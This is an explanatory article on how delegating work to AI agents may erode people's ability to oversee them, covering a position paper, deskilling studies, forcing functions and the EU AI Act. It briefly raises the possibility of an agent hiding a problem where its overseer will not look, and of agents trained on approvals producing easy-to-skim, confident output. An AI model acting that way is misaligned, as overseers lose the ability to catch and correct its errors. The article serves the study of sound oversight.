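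1. Good oversight takes sustained attention, knowledge of the current state of the work, and enough skill in the task to recognise a bad step.
2. People who delegate get fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and work through problems, so these abilities weaken. Newcomers may never acquire them.
3. Weaker overseers rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, and approve more readily.
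4. Developers may treat those approvals as evidence of success when they train the next system, which then learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
5. Such output makes careful oversight harder still.

They add a darker possibility, that an agent which can predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep a problem where nobody will look.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its steps have much more support than others. The tests with planted errors and dangerous commands have already shown that attention lapses within a session. The second step predicts that people who have used AI for a while will do worse without it, or be worse at judging its work, than if they hadn't used it. Those tests can't show this. The fourth step is a hypothesis about how companies use approval data. It is plausible because users do reward agreeable output,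 but Mitchell and colleagues don't point to a deployed agent that has gone through the whole loop.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns documents to judge, while an agent takes actions in a plan that is still changing. The second is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that reading an explanation draws on the same tired attention, and that the explanation can itself anchor the reader's judgment. The third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences inherits the faults of its raters. The reply about adaptation is the weakest. It shows that agents demand more of people than search engines do, but not that people won't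 learn to meet the demand. Its evidence for the harm itself comes partly from self-reports and one study of brain activity.

### What studies of skill have found

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. Those with the chatbot showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. This fits the idea that they were thinking less about the essay at the time, but it doesn't show that they had become less able to write without a chatbot. Only 18 people returned for the session in which participants switched between working with the chatbot and without it.

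The best-known evidence of declining skill among working professionals comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

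But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never received the system. The patients and the workload may have differed between the two periods. The system also marked suspicious spots on a screen, which is very different from carrying out a whole task as an agent does. The result is a warning that deserves a follow-up, but it does not show how agents affect their users.

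Learning is easier to study, because researchers can assign people at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. They had finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who delegated the coding scored below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more. But participants chose their own way of working, so the higher scorers may have learned more because they were more curious.

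A larger experiment in Turkish schools supports the idea that design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Pupils with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. By contrast, Kestin and colleagues found in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) that 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class on the same material.

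So AI doesn't necessarily erode skill. People seem to learn less when it does the part of the work they needed to practise, and more when it makes them do that part themselves. Delegating to an agent mostly means letting it do that part. But none of these studies measured whether months of delegating make people worse at overseeing an agent, which is what Mitchell and colleagues claim. The study of programmers and planted defects comes closest, and in it experience with agents made no detectable difference.

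Not every skill is worth keeping. Ruth can look up the code for travel meals if she forgets it, but if she forgets what a normal hotel bill looks like, she can no longer recognise a total of 9,800 euros as absurd.

### Committing to a view first

Ruth could write down which measure she would use for the Copenhagen trips, and why, before she asks the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to an answer first because people agree more readily with a suggestion they see before forming a view. She can also compare her written answer with her final choice.

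The coin-flip trial gives a rough idea of how much a prior view helps. Of the people who had taken a side that the agent opposed, 40 percent kept it, whereas across all decisions people went against the agent only 14 percent of the time. Nobody assigned participants to take a side, so those who did may have been more stubborn or better informed. The figures still suggest that a prior view helps but often isn't enough.

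A cognitive forcing function builds the same idea into the software by making people think as they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing healthier substitutes for meal ingredients. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation. Those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. Participants also liked these designs less, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings would probably remove the feature.

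Forcing also takes time. A 30-second pause on each of four judgement calls takes two minutes, but the same pause on all 140 receipts would take 70, and Ruth would soon be clicking through without thinking. Forcing makes most sense for the few choices that could change the conclusion.

### Asking for the opposing case

According to KIberblick, the agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, but they didn't test either remedy. Older research on anchoring is encouraging. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had car experts value a used car after hearing a suggested price, and the suggestion influenced them less when they first had to name reasons against it. But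 those experts produced the reasons themselves. An agent that writes both cases can still make one more attractive, and Ruth would have to read twice as much.

It may be more useful to ask how much the choice matters. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under the alternatives before he signs an analysis. The trial's four decisions had two options each, which makes 16 possible analyses. An agent could run them all in little more time than one. If 15 of the 16 put the gain above the board's threshold, the analyst needn't worry about which method the agent chose. If only 8 do, the recommendation depends on judgement, and the analyst should tell the board.

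Running every combination covers only the alternatives that somebody thought to list. Even with all 16 results, the board still has to decide whether it cares more about yield or cost. Counting the results as votes would also be a mistake, since some combinations may suit the question much better than others. But running them all does reveal the judgement, which a search for errors can't do because neither option is an error.

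### Practising without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided. They report no measurement of how well this works, and neither do the studies above. The colonoscopy result is weak evidence that casual practice isn't enough to maintain skill, since those doctors were still doing some examinations unaided when their detection rate fell.

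Based on the times in the trial, an analyst who does nine analyses with the agent at 65 minutes each and a tenth alone in 90 minutes would spend 675 minutes instead of 650, or about 4 percent more. The drop in quality matters more. With serious flaws in 55 percent of unaided analyses and 6 percent of assisted ones, the overall rate would rise from 6 to about 11 percent. Those rates come from the small, self-selected comparison, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest treating the unaided analysis as an exercise and having the agent do the same job separately before anyone relies on the result.

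Ruth, for example, could enter one month's receipts by hand before she opens the agent's version. She would remember what her purchases normally cost, and any difference between the two sheets would reveal a mistake, either hers or the agent's. She would learn much less by reading the agent's sheet first and accepting it.

An employer can test whether such habits are working by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many of the errors people catch. Mitchell and colleagues list this measure alongside breaks, rotating people between tasks and watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. They admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the metric instead of reviewing carefully. An employer that also rewards staff for the volume of work they approve should expect them to approve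 more.

### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override, reverse or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

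The original application date was 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Ruth's expense agent and a tool for analysing farm data would probably not count as high-risk.

Where the article does apply, awareness will be the hardest of its expectations to meet. A provider can install a stop button and document a system's limits, but neither ensures awareness. In the coin-flip trial, the analysts had the authority to reject every suggestion and the training to recognize reasons to do so, yet those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.
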